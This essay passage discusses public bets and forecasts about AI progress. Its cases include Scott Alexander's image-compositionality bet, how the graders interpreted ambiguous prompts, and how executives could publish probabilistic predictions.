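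The graders also had to interpret the prompts. One asked for a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat", which doesn't specify who is wearing the hat. Surge AI reported that its graders agreed the cat was most likely meant to be wearing it. Even agreed terms can be ambiguous, so the graders used an ordinary reading.

The Metaculus community gave a 90% chance that an image model would satisfy Chen in 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). When Chen's team tested newer models in January 2024, the best passed two prompts, one short of a win. The 90% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. We can't tell how much of the error came from overrating the models and how much from expecting a more lenient judge.

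On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o produced a correct image for all five prompts, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander needed only three correct images, so he would have won even without the basketball and one other picture. In 2022 he had exactly three by his own count, so he would not have won if any one of them had been rejected.

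The bet's terms fixed the date, the number of attempts, the pass mark and who would judge, but not how much the result meant. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds to say he won the bet as specified, but denied that AI had therefore mastered the general skill of combining parts into wholes. Alexander himself showed that 4o still failed on a longer prompt.

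A bet also reveals less about a forecaster's probability than a stated percentage does. At even odds, each side only has to think it has a better than 50% chance of winning. jessicata's list includes a bet by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a top journal within five years, at "3:1 odds in my favor". If that means he wins three times what he risks, he only has to think the chance is above 25%.

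Executives seldom take such bets, and Musk didn't respond to either of Marcus's million-dollar offers. But executives can get most of the benefit without an opponent by publishing the test, the date and a probability in advance. Suppose Amodei had given a 65% chance in March 2025 that Claude would write 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic by 10 September. He would almost certainly have been wrong, but people could have argued about whether merged lines were worth forecasting instead of about what he meant.
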